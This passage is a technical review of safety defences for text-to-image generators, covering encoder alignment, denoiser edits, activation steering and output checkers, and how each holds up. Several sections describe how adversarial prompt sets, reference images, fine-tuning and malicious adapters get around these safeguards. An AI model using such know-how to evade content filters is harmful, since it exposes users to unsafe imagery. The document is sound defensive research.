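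Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart each lie sin 30° = 0.5 from their mean, so their spread, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25. If training brings them to 50 degrees apart, each lies sin 25° ≈ 0.42 from the mean and the spread is 0.18, so the ratio of new to old spread is 0.71. Each vector needs to turn only 5 degrees, so its cosine similarity to its old position is still 0.996. A loss that checks each prompt separately would therefore be about 0.004, although the spread has fallen by 29%.

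Neighbourhood overlap measures whether each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours:

J = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

N is the set of a prompt's K nearest neighbours under the original encoder, and N′ is the set under the retrained one. For example, "Three golden retrievers" should be close to "Three dogs" and far from a prompt about a cat. If K is 5 and three neighbours stay the same, the two sets contain seven different prompts in total, so J is 3/7, or 0.43.

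DES has a spread ratio of 0.80 and an average overlap of 0.52, while AdvUnlearn has a ratio of about 0.71 and an overlap of 0.50. Yousaf and colleagues call the combination of crowding and changed neighbours semantic collapse. They argue that it makes the denoiser less able to distinguish similar prompts, so details such as number and colour go wrong.

For DES, the TIFA loss across question categories correlated with the spread ratio at −0.86 and with neighbourhood overlap at −0.90, so the categories whose embeddings changed most also tended to lose most. Food had the lowest spread ratio, at 0.68, and the largest loss.

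These correlations are strong but rest on about eleven categories from a single method. The categories are not independent, because one prompt can supply questions about animals, numbers and places, and even if they were, a 95% confidence interval for −0.86 would run from about −0.96 to −0.54. A single extreme category, such as food, can also strengthen a correlation. The crowding and the wrong answers could both have another cause, such as how far training moved the words for each kind of object.

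Comparisons between methods raise further doubts about how much semantic collapse explains. DES and AdvUnlearn have almost the same neighbourhood overlap, but their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points. MACE loses 13.7 points even though it leaves the text encoder's output unchanged, so semantic collapse can't be the only thing that makes a model worse at rendering detail.

### SAGE: preserving the relations between prompts

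A better test of the diagnosis is to prevent the collapse and see whether the TIFA score recovers. Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization (SAGE) adds two losses to those of DES to prevent the collapse.

The spread loss penalises crowding:

L_spread = max(0, S₀ − S_θ)

where S₀ is the spread under the original encoder and S_θ is the spread under the one in training. In the example above, the loss is 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07. It is zero if the spread stays the same or grows. A version that also penalised growth did worse, with an average ASR of 2.4% instead of 1.1%, perhaps because the encoder needs some freedom to rearrange prompts as it moves the unsafe ones.

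The neighbour loss takes each harmless prompt's 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder and compares their cosine similarities before and after training:

L_neighbour = 1 − corr(C_θ, C₀)

C₀ and C_θ are the lists of similarities under the original and current encoders, and corr is their correlation. The loss is zero if the pattern of similarities is unchanged. Correlation ignores uniform shifts, so this loss would not change if every similarity rose by 0.1, but the spread loss penalizes such a shift.

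Applying the neighbour loss directly weakens the defence, because restoring the old relations between harmless prompts can bring back some of the similarity to "nudity" that DES removes. SAGE therefore adds the original embedding of "nudity" to each harmless prompt's current embedding before computing C_θ. If the encoder has subtracted exactly that vector from every harmless prompt's embedding, adding it back restores the original similarities and the loss is zero. This way, the encoder can preserve the relations between prompts without keeping the nudity direction in their embeddings.

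Without this shift, the average ASR in a smaller test was 4.3% instead of 1.1%, and the ASR on Ring-A-Bell was 14.0% instead of 2.8%. CLIPScore was only 0.1 points higher. The main ablation adds the two losses to DES separately and together:

| Losses | TIFA | Average ASR | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES alone | 71.6 | 1.0% | 25.5 |
| DES + spread | 74.5 | 1.1% | 26.2 |
| DES + neighbour | 76.0 | 1.7% | 26.2 |
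| DES + both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2% | 26.4 |

The neighbour loss and the spread loss each recover most of what DES had lost. The neighbour loss alone gives the best TIFA score, almost equal to the unprotected model's 76.3. Adding the spread loss lowers that score by 0.6 points but also slightly lowers ASR. SAGE scores higher than DES on food (83.5 compared with 71.1) and on the long prompts (53.0 compared with 44.5).

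This is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations, although any extra protection for harmless prompts might have helped. The kind of protection does seem to matter, because giving DES's safe loss more weight restored CLIPScore but also greatly increased ASR, whereas SAGE restored CLIPScore by a similar amount with hardly any loss of safety. SAGE's spread ratio is 0.96, but its neighbourhood overlap is still only 0.63, so the model can evidently tolerate considerable change in which prompts are neighbours.

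Small differences in ASR between versions of SAGE deserve little weight. The average ASR was 3.8% with 5 neighbours, 1.1% with 15, 3.3% with 20, 3.2% with 25, 1.4% with 50, 4.1% with 75 and 2.3% with 100. These figures show no trend, and much of the variation comes from Ring-A-Bell, which has only 107 prompts. The team chose 15 neighbours using samples from the same prompt sets used for the final tests, so the headline ASR of 1.2% may be slightly too low. However, SAGE performed well in U3-Attack, a white-box test, where Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 1.3% of SAGE's images, compared with 6.8% for AdvUnlearn and 84.5% for the unprotected model.

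SAGE's results are weaker in settings other than nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4. On v2.1, it lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7 and still had an average ASR of 12.2%, including 30.8% on Ring-A-Bell. A broader version for v1.5, which also covers violence, hate and other harms, lowered the average ASR on those I2P categories from 30.1% to 1.4%, but CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9. DES had a smaller drop in CLIPScore when it lost 4.7 TIFA points, so covering more kinds of harm probably still makes images match harmless prompts substantially less well. An operator also has to name each unwanted concept in advance.

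### Denoiser edits have a cost too

Methods that edit the denoiser instead of the encoder can also make images less faithful to harmless prompts. RECE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention weights, keeps a TIFA score of 74.8 but leaves an average ASR of 18.1%. MACE lowers the ASR to 7.4%, but its TIFA score falls to 62.6. STEREO reaches an ASR of 2.5% with a TIFA score of 69.9. DES is both safer and more faithful to harmless prompts than either MACE or STEREO. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) also lists STEREO as one of the two methods that interfered most with unrelated concepts when the target was Van Gogh's style.

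How much a denoiser edit degrades performance on harmless prompts can depend on the version tested. MACE lowered the GenEval score by 40.5% in tests by Yousaf and colleagues, but by only 15.9% in tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues. The choice of tasks explains little of this gap, because the smaller loss is still about 15% on the four tasks that both teams used. MACE's FID also differed, at 24.87 and 18.82, so the two teams may have used different weights or settings.

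The most aggressive denoiser methods damaged performance on harmless prompts far more than any encoder method did. SalUn and EraseDiff removed nudity from the images for all 200 I2P test prompts, but SalUn lost 48.2% of its T2I-CompBench++ score and EraseDiff lost 83.7%. SPM kept its full score but removed nudity for only 59% of the prompts.

ACE, another edit to the model, is an exception to this pattern. It removed nudity for 99.5% of the prompts with no change in its average on T2I-CompBench++ and a slight gain on GenEval. However, its score on two-dimensional spatial relations, which is part of that average, fell by 31.2%, and its score on the rewritten I2P prompts fell by 14.7%. These tests also used only ordinary prompts. RECE removed nudity for 97.5% of them, but adversarial prompts succeeded against it fairly often, so ACE's result does not show that it could match SAGE under attack.

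Another option is to leave the whole generator frozen and add a separate module that corrects unsafe requests. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) does this with SafePatch, which starts as a copy of part of the denoiser and initially has no effect on the output. This preserves quality on harmless prompts, but the extra module adds computation to every image, which a retrained text encoder does not.

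## Newer generators, image inputs and models changed after release

The argument for repairing the text encoder assumes that the model is G(τ(p)), where a single encoder τ supplies all the content from the prompt p and the generator G never changes. Stable Diffusion v1.4 fits that description, but many newer systems don't. Some use several encoders, some accept an image along with the prompt, and users often fine-tune open models on their own images. These differences can let harmful content bypass the repaired encoder or change how the generator uses the encoder's output.

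### Several encoders and joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3.5 encodes each prompt with two CLIP encoders and T5, while FLUX.1 uses one CLIP encoder and T5. A model with three encoders has the form G(τ₁(p), τ₂(p), τ₃(p)), so repairing τ₁ alone leaves the original meaning in the other two encodings. The Embedding Sanitizer probably had this problem on SDXL.

Both generators also replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, and cross-attention with joint attention. Cross-attention leaves the prompt embedding unchanged. In joint attention, the text tokens and image tokens form one sequence, and every token can attend to every other:

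[T′; X′] = softmax([Q_T; Q_X] [K_T; K_X]ᵀ / √d) · [V_T; V_X]

T and X are the text and image tokens, and the semicolons mean that one set is stacked on the other. Information now flows both ways between them, so the text vectors change from layer to layer and pick up visual content. A safe prompt embedding at the input therefore doesn't guarantee that the text vectors stay safe deeper in the network. FLUX.1 starts with double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, then uses single-stream blocks, which share weights between them.

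Encoder alignment still works on these models, but less well. Ahn and Jung found that DES lowered the average ASR on four adversarial sets from 56.4% to 8.9% on FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, DES had lowered it to 0.52% from a higher starting point. TEA is also less effective on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on v1.4. These generators differ in their encoders, denoisers and training data, so the results don't show which difference makes alignment less effective.

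DES did less well in an outside test on FLUX.1-dev, reported in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). On 1,039 adversarial prompts, DES reduced the number of unsafe images from 449 to 242, a cut of 46%. Two methods that edit the denoiser, UCE and ESD, left 239 and 193, so DES performed about as well as UCE but worse than ESD. On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, DES reduced the number from 207 to 81. It had almost no effect on harmless prompts, with a CLIPScore of 31.30 compared with 31.31 for the unprotected model. The small changes on both harmful and harmless prompts suggest that the retrained encoder had less influence over the image than it has in v1.4, although Yang and colleagues may also have used different settings from Ahn and Jung.

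### Text encoder or transformer?

If the text encoder has less influence in these models, a defence might work better inside the transformer. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two locations. Its method, SafeDIG, trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations for safe prompts and for their harmful counterparts. At run time, it moves the model's activations towards those for safe prompts or away from harmful features.

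They trained the autoencoders on six of the seven I2P categories, then adapted them to the seventh, sexual content, by retraining only the half that rebuilds the vector. The table shows the share of FLUX.1-dev images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, with ten images per prompt.

| Position of the edit | All I2P, before adapting | All I2P, after adapting | Sexual prompts, after adapting | FID, after adapting |
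|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.74% | – | 16.49% | – |
| Text encoder | 19.74% | 20.51% | 12.94% | 1.44 |
| Double-stream blocks | 24.25% | 18.93% | 11.79% | 6.36 |
| Single-stream blocks | 21.76% | 24.40% | 14.69% | 11.89 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the double-stream blocks are the best place to intervene, but their advantage after adaptation is only one or two percentage points. Before adaptation, editing the text encoder gave the lowest rate. It also gave a much lower FID, which here seems to measure how far the edit moved images from the model's usual output. The case for the double-stream blocks is stronger on the adversarial prompts in MMA, where Xue and colleagues found edits at the other two positions less reliable.

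The full method ranks the possible positions and types of edit before training and uses the best-ranked combination. It lowered the share of flagged images to 11.51% on FLUX.1-dev, well below the share in every row of the table, and from 45.71% to 25.69% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The selection step therefore seems to matter more than the difference between editing the text encoder and editing the double-stream blocks.

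These rates look less reassuring when users can try again. If each image independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, ten images from one prompt have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of including at least one unsafe image. Xue and colleagues also counted the prompts for which at least one of the ten images was unsafe. By this measure, SafeDIG lowered the rate only from 53.97% to 38.01% on FLUX.1-dev and from 77.79% to 55.36% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

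Xue and colleagues also found that SAFREE, a defence that edits the prompt embedding, had opposite effects on two recent generators. It lowered the share of flagged images from 45.71% to 36.76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but raised it from 24.74% to 30.06% on FLUX.1-dev. They adapted SAFREE to these models themselves, so their version may not be the best possible one.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Conditioned Activation Transport, which they tested on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, an autoregressive generator that predicts an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. The method averages a layer's activations z over all tokens to get z̄ and adds the same correction to every token:

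z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

T is a small network that maps unsafe activations to safe ones, and α sets the strength. C is a gate that equals 1 when the activations resemble those of unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise, in which case the layer's output does not change. The loss for T resembles those for encoder alignment:

L = ‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

Here z_u and z_s are the average activations for an unsafe prompt and its safe counterpart. The first term moves the unsafe activations to the safe ones, and the second keeps the safe activations unchanged. For training and testing, the team used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a woman in a bikini bottom walking towards the surf, and the unsafe prompt describes a nude woman doing the same.

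The next table shows the ASR on held-out unsafe prompts when the method corrected different parts of each model. The CLIPScores are for harmless captions and are not multiplied by 100.

| Part corrected | Z-Image ASR | Z-Image CLIPScore | Infinity ASR | Infinity CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Text encoder | 2.17% | 0.32 | 30.43% | 0.32 |
| Image generator | 35.65% | 0.34 | 33.04% | 0.32 |
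| Both | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a defence should correct both the text encoder and the image generator. That holds for Infinity, but on Z-Image, correcting the text encoder alone gave the lowest ASR and lowered CLIPScore by only 0.01. The test set has about 230 unsafe prompts, so the rates of 2.17% and 6.96% correspond to roughly 5 and 16 unsafe images. Correcting only the image generator didn't help in either model.

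The result for Infinity may understate what a text-side correction can do, because all three versions used the same strength and gate, which had worked well for correcting both parts. A correction applied to only one part may need to be stronger. The best version for Z-Image used no gate, so the second term of the loss was apparently enough to protect harmless prompts there.

### Harm from a reference image

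Generators such as FLUX.1-Kontext can edit a picture that the user supplies. The model becomes G(τ(p), r), where r is the reference image, and the text encoder does not affect r. If someone uploads a nude picture and asks to add a necklace, the prompt is harmless, so even a perfect encoder would encode it as usual.

Joint attention can carry unsafe content from a reference image into the new image. Suppose a token in the new image has attention scores of 2 for a text token, 3 for a reference-image token and 0 for itself. The softmax converts these scores to weights of about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. Replacing the text token's content with something harmless would still leave about 71% of the mixture coming from the reference image.

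Yang and colleagues measured these flows by averaging attention weights between groups of tokens over ten prompts. When FLUX.1-dev generated an image from text, the flow from text to image was strongest in the first three denoising steps. After that, the image tokens attended mainly to each other, and the text had little influence. When FLUX.1-Kontext edited a picture, the flow from the reference image was the strongest for most of the process, and the instruction had less influence.

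They then tested defences on unsafe reference images that FLUX.1-dev had produced from the adversarial prompts. The editor returned 402 unsafe images without protection and 390 with DES. UCE and ESD, which edit the denoiser, did not solve the problem either, with 397 unsafe images each. DES did better on unsafe references from the I2P prompts, where it reduced the number of unsafe images from 175 to 115.

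The Unified Visual Safety Regulator looks for harmful content in the tokens of the image being generated, instead of in the prompt or reference image. It stores the internal vectors of unsafe regions from two example images. During generation, it compares each patch of the new image with these vectors and marks the patches that are similar enough. It then weakens the marked patches' attention to the text and reference image, strengthens their attention to safe parts of the new image, and adds random noise to the marked patches in the early steps.

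In editing, the method reduced the 402 unsafe images to 151, and the 175 from I2P references to 46. In generation from text, it reduced the 449 unsafe images to 97, which is 78% fewer than the unprotected model produced. Yang and colleagues report an erase rate of 91% for generation from text, but they calculate it as the share of all prompts that gave a safe image. Generation took 25 seconds for unsafe images and 21 for safe ones, compared with 19 both without the method and with DES.

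An ablation complicates the information-flow explanation. When the team removed the noise but still altered the attention, 39.4% of the images generated from text were unsafe, compared with 43.2% for the unprotected model and 9.3% for the full method. Locating the unsafe patches was evidently useful, but most of the reduction came from erasing their content with noise. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in editing, where weakening the attention was more effective. This makes sense if a reference image keeps supplying the same content long after the noise has stopped.

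### Associations learned from training data

An innocent prompt can also produce an unsafe image without a reference image. Schramowski and colleagues found that "japanese body" usually produced nudity in v1.4. To see how much training data contributes, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator from scratch on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Most of the training images came from other image generators. They tested each version on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts intended to produce unsafe images.

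On the unsafe prompts, the share of unsafe images rose from 18.3% when the training data contained no unsafe images to 29.2% when 9.6% of it was unsafe. On the safe prompts, the share stayed at about 1% regardless of how much of the training data was unsafe. This suggests accidental harm is rare in ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out associations like the one with "japanese body". A general set of safe prompts would rarely include such a phrase, and the synthetic training images may not share the biases of pictures from the web.

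The experiment also compares the effects of the data and the encoder. The table shows the share of unsafe images across all 10,000 prompts.

| Text encoder | Original data (1.2% unsafe) | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Safe-CLIP and ordinary CLIP have the same design, so comparing them isolates the effect of alignment. Switching to Safe-CLIP with the original data lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points, while filtering the data and keeping ordinary CLIP lowered it by 3.8. Doing both nearly halved the rate. Friedrich and colleagues think encoder alignment should be planned before training, because swapping the encoder of a finished generator is difficult. DES and TEA avoid much of this difficulty by keeping harmless embeddings close to the originals.

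Even with filtered data and Safe-CLIP, nearly one image in ten was unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the harm that survives filtering to the text encoder, but these remaining unsafe images must have other causes as well. The filter may have missed some unsafe training images, and a generator can combine harmless things into a harmful scene. Some of the remaining rate also comes from measurement error or from how "unsafe" is defined. Four safety classifiers gave rates from about 9% to 19% for the model with T5-Gemma and filtered data.

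They also found that newer public generators tend to produce unsafe images more often than older ones. Images of nudity have stayed fairly stable, while images of self-harm have increased sharply. They suggest that developers filter training data more carefully for nudity than for other harms, and that more realistic pictures are more likely to count as unsafe. Most encoder methods target nudity, so they would do little about the increase in self-harm images.

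### Offensive words drawn in the picture

Newer generators can draw legible text, which older ones rarely could, so they can put a slur on a sign or a T-shirt. A detector trained on nudity and violence may miss it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged only 33% of images from Stable Diffusion 3 that contained offensive words. Whether a phrase is offensive can also depend on the rest of the image. "Yellow fever" on a hospital wall names a disease, but beside people of a particular ethnic group it can read as a sexual remark.

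Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, first tried to keep offensive words out of generated images by changing the text encoder. They collected 437 offensive words, used GPT-4 to find a harmless replacement for each, and put both into sentences, such as one about a panda holding a sign. They then retrained the two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 to give each offensive sentence the embedding of its harmless partner. They ran the model without T5, its third encoder, to avoid another source of offensive content. This leaves the problem of multiple encoders unsolved, because a user with the complete model would still have an unaligned T5.

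Their main measure is the distance between the requested word and the closest text in the image, counted in single-character edits. If the requested word is "belt" and the image contains "bell", the distance is 1. A good defence should raise the distance for offensive words and leave it unchanged for harmless ones. After retraining, it rose by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for harmless ones. The defence did more damage to harmless text when measured by the F1 score, which compares the characters in the image with those in the requested word. That score fell from 90 to 60 for harmless words and from 92.6 to 69.1 for offensive ones. The damage to harmless text may be partly because the loss they describe has no term to preserve harmless prompts.

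In the published version, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) stopped retraining CLIP and retrained only the generator's text-drawing layers. They say they switched because retraining CLIP consistently did worse than retraining the generator and can't be applied to every architecture. DeepFloyd, for example, uses T5 and has no CLIP encoder.

The new method trains the generator on pairs of images that differ only in the word they show. Given the offensive prompt, the generator learns to produce the image with the harmless word, while the text encoder stays frozen. An earlier study had found that a few attention layers control the drawing of text. On Stable Diffusion 3, training only these layers raised the distance for offensive words by 3.63, compared with 0.49 when all the joint attention layers were trained.

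Harmless text still got worse, with its distance rising by 2.07. In a user study, people recognised 26.6% of offensive words, down from 78.7%, but recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83.4% to 55.4%. The published method therefore removes more offensive text than the encoder version did, but its figures don't show that it is more selective. The models in the two versions also started from different scores, so a close comparison isn't possible, but drawn text remains a weak point for both approaches.

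### Models changed after release

Anyone with a model's open weights can replace an aligned text encoder with the original. Many users who don't want to do this still fine-tune the model on their own pictures, for example to teach it a style or a product. The SPQR benchmark tests whether a safeguard survives such fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues applied eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion v1.5, fine-tuned the models on harmless images and captions, and measured how much harmful output returned.

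Of the eleven methods, only AdvUnlearn is known mainly for retraining the text encoder, and it was among the least robust. After full fine-tuning on COCO, its robustness score was 0.159 (higher is better), while RECE, which edits the denoiser, scored 0.980. Fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi lowered most methods' scores further, and AdvUnlearn averaged 0.138.

These scores are better read as a ranking than as measurements. The published formula is

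R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the increase in harmful output, so a model whose safety doesn't change should score 0.5. SalUn produced harmful images only 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning, so even a fall to zero could give it no more than about 0.55. Yet the benchmark lists it at 1.000 in one test.

One of the three fine-tuning procedures changed only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and AdvUnlearn scored just 0.120 after it. If Alam and colleagues used AdvUnlearn's standard version, the repaired encoder was still in place and produced the same embeddings as before. The denoiser had presumably learned to extract more from those embeddings, which would also fit the improvement in CLIPScore and FID after full fine-tuning. A developer who checked only those two scores would conclude that the update had gone well.

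The benchmark did not include DES, TEA or SAGE, so AdvUnlearn's result may not apply to them, although they also depend on an unchanged denoiser. RECE's success doesn't show that denoiser edits are generally durable, since FMN, which fine-tunes the denoiser, scored only 0.149 after full fine-tuning on COCO.

Fine-tuning may make a generator less safe for reasons unrelated to its safeguard. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which their classifier flagged as unsafe. The rate of unsafe output rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points, including a rise from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on fully filtered data. They suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures of all kinds, including harmful ones.

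Users can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that someone has trained specifically to produce unsafe images. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, tested defences on FLUX.1-dev with such an adapter. Their method uses attention patterns to detect harm. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, learns which patterns in each attention head tend to accompany unsafe images. At every denoising step, the method looks for a new attention pattern φ that minimises

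‖φ − Φ_safe‖² + λ · ⟨φ, W_unsafe⟩ + (1/η) · KL(φ ‖ Φ)

The first term keeps φ close to a safe reference pattern from the base model. The second penalises overlap with the learned unsafe pattern, W_unsafe. The third limits the change from the current pattern Φ, and λ and η set the balance between the terms. The transformer then repeats the step with the corrected attention.

This defence lowered the share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity from 56.3% to 39.6% on I2P, but only from 81.5% to 70.5% on SneakyPrompt. On I2P, the share was 53.8% with UCE and rose to 59.4% with ESD, so neither of these common denoiser edits helped much against the adapter. A vision-language model flagged far fewer of the same I2P images, 8.1% without the defence and 1.7% with it. Azam and colleagues did not test an aligned text encoder, but the adapter changes how the denoiser responds to an embedding, so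 an embedding that was harmless in the original model may no longer be harmless.

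## Encoder-side and output-side defences compared

A repaired text encoder protects users only as long as the denoiser turns harmless embeddings into harmless pictures, and reference images, fine-tuning and adapters can all prevent this. An output-side defence examines the picture itself, so it can catch harm from any source, but it usually has to wait until the model has finished generating the image, and then it can only refuse to show it. Few studies compare the two approaches directly, and the usual scores do not capture an important difference between them.

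### How an output check works

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into a vector v. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the checker then compares v with 17 stored vectors, each for a sexually explicit concept:

block the image if cos(v, cⱼ) > t for any j from 1 to 17

Here cⱼ is the stored vector for concept j and t is a threshold. If t were 0.20, the checker would return a picture whose highest similarity was 0.19 unchanged but replace one at 0.21 with a black square. The checker does not use the prompt, so disguised wording has no direct effect on it. But it lets through a picture of a stabbing, because none of the stored concepts covers violence.

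Newer output checks use an ordinary image classifier trained on generated pictures. *InGuard*, a safety system from Alibaba, uses a ConvNeXt-Base network fine-tuned to recognise pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. It caught 95.45% of risky finished pictures from the generator Z-Image-Turbo but also interfered with 8.77% of harmless requests.

### Blocked images and changed images

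Qiu and colleagues compared the safety checker with their Embedding Sanitizer on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The sanitizer subtracts harmful content from the prompt embedding. The table gives erasure rates for nudity.

| Test prompts | Items detected without a defence | Safety checker | Embedding Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual prompts in I2P | 674 | 65.28% | 90.21% |
| SneakyPrompt | 581 | 64.37% | 90.88% |
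| Ring-A-Bell | 3,596 | 96.77% | 99.14% |
| MMA | 1,738 | 65.88% | 85.16% |
| Average of the three adversarial sets | – | 75.67% | 91.73% |

The averages give each adversarial set equal weight, although Ring-A-Bell supplies 61% of the detected items. Pooling all the items gives about 84.5% for the checker and 94.2% for the sanitiser, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 10.

The two columns also describe different outcomes for users. The checker replaces each blocked picture with a black square, which removes all of that picture's body parts from the count. If 100 pictures contain three counted body parts each and the checker blocks 65 of them, 195 of the 300 body parts disappear, for an erasure rate of 65%. Users receive 65 black squares and the other 35 pictures unchanged.

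A sanitiser with an erasure rate of 90% leaves 30 items. If each is in a different picture, 30 pictures are still unsafe, nearly as many as with the checker, although each shows less. If the items are concentrated in ten pictures, only ten are still unsafe. The erasure rate is the same in both cases. It also doesn't measure whether the pictures are usable, so a checker that blocked every image would score 100%.

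The detector's settings may also favour the sanitiser. Qiu and colleagues counted every NudeNet detection, however low its confidence, so some of what the checker "missed" may be mild content or false detections, which it was never meant to block.

### Stopping an image partway through

A detector that runs during denoising can avoid some of the wasted computation. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, start from the observation that the early steps determine much of a picture's content. In one example, they used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for every later step, and the finished picture still contained blood.

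Their detector, Wukong, runs at step 10, out of about 50. It takes the denoiser's internal features just before the last cross-attention layer and reuses that layer's weights with the roles reversed. Normally the image regions supply the queries and the prompt supplies the keys. In Wukong, seven words for kinds of harm supply the queries Q, and the image regions supply the keys K and values V:

F = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

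Each row of F collects features from the regions that best match one kind of harm. A small trained network turns each row into a probability, and generation stops if any probability exceeds 0.5.

The team measured accuracy on SDXL with the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsafe image above a random safe one, where chance is 0.5. On I2P, Wukong scored 0.877 and the best of seven text filters scored 0.818. The gap was much larger on adversarial prompts. Wukong scored 0.834 on MMA, 0.879 on SneakyPrompt and 0.918 on Ring-A-Bell, while no text filter scored above 0.66 on any of them.

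Random starting noise limits what any text filter can do, because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. Only 32% of the SDXL images from I2P prompts were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. A filter that checks only the prompt must either block or allow all ten attempts.

Stopping at step 10 took about 1.9 seconds, while the team estimated that generating and checking a full image would take over 10 seconds. Their timings for the separate stages add up to only 7.9 seconds for 50 steps, not counting any image classifier, so stopping early may be closer to four times as fast than five. An image that passes the check takes about 0.12 seconds longer than it would without the check.

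Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they did not test any image filter for accuracy. They also built Wukong for U-Nets and left diffusion transformers to future work.

InGuard's latent detector works on newer generators that use flow matching, in which the model predicts a velocity that carries the noise towards the finished latent. Partway through, this gives an estimate of the result:

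x̂ = x + (1 − t) · v

Here x is the current latent, v is the predicted velocity, and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent. If one number in the latent is 0.4 at t = 0.5 and its velocity is 1.0, the estimate of its finished value is 0.9. The denoiser has already computed v, so the estimate itself takes almost no extra compute.

A classifier for photographs can't process latents directly, so InGuard first trained a copy of one to reproduce the original's features from photographs encoded as latents, then fine-tuned the copy on latents from real generations. On Z-Image-Turbo, the first stage raised the average F1 score, which balances missed risks against false alarms, by 3.55 points with 5,000 labelled examples but by only 0.82 points with 50,000.

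The final detector runs after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps. Its F1 score was 0.26 to 1.71 points lower than that of the same kind of network run on finished images. This comparison is direct, unlike Wukong's, and suggests that waiting for the last step improves accuracy only slightly.

### InGuard on five current generators

InGuard combines the latent detector with a prompt classifier and an embedding editor on the text side. The classifier uses the averaged prompt embedding to rate pornography and gore from 0 to 5. InGuard blocks the most explicit prompts, edits the embeddings of those with intermediate risk and leaves the others unchanged. The latent detector then checks every image the model starts to generate.

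The text encoders in these generators are large language models, so the classifier can be small. With 6 to 16 million parameters of its own, it gave the right pornography level for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for a separate text classifier with 282 million parameters.

InGuard's embedding editor builds on SAFREE, which either cleans a token's vector or leaves it alone, so a token just below the threshold keeps all its harmful content. InGuard's editor blends the two versions instead:

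p′ = (1 − γ) · p + γ · p̂

Here p is the original vector, p̂ is the cleaned one, and γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the token's risk score, reaching 0.5 at the threshold. The editor also skips the concepts for any kind of risk the classifier rated zero, so it does not use the nudity concepts on a gory prompt with a pornography level of 0.

Of the flagged prompts that had produced an unsafe image, the editor made 29.9% to 67.6% safe, depending on the generator, and SAFREE made 21.4% to 58.2% safe. Both did worst on HunyuanImage-2.1, perhaps because its second text encoder carries part of the request. Even the best result leaves about a third of these images unsafe, so InGuard depends heavily on blocking.

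The team compared the whole system with a conventional pair of safeguards, a text filter before generation and an image classifier after it. The test used 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote from real images. About 2,400 were pornographic, 2,100 gory and 2,500 about protected characters. The set also included harmless prompts written to resemble risky ones. A harmless request counted as "disturbed" if a system blocked it or produced an image that no longer matched the prompt.

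| Generator | Safe, no defence | Safe, filter and classifier | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, filter and classifier | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
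| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

The two systems are about equally safe on four of the five generators, and InGuard disturbs far fewer harmless requests. But blocked requests count as safe in the safety rate, so it does not measure how many risky requests produced a usable picture.

The comparison of disturbance is also uneven. The text filter blocked prompts at pornography level 3 or above, or gore level 2 or above, while InGuard blocked outright only at pornography level 5 and, on three of the generators, gore level 4 or 5. A more lenient text filter, followed by the same image classifier, might also have disturbed fewer requests.

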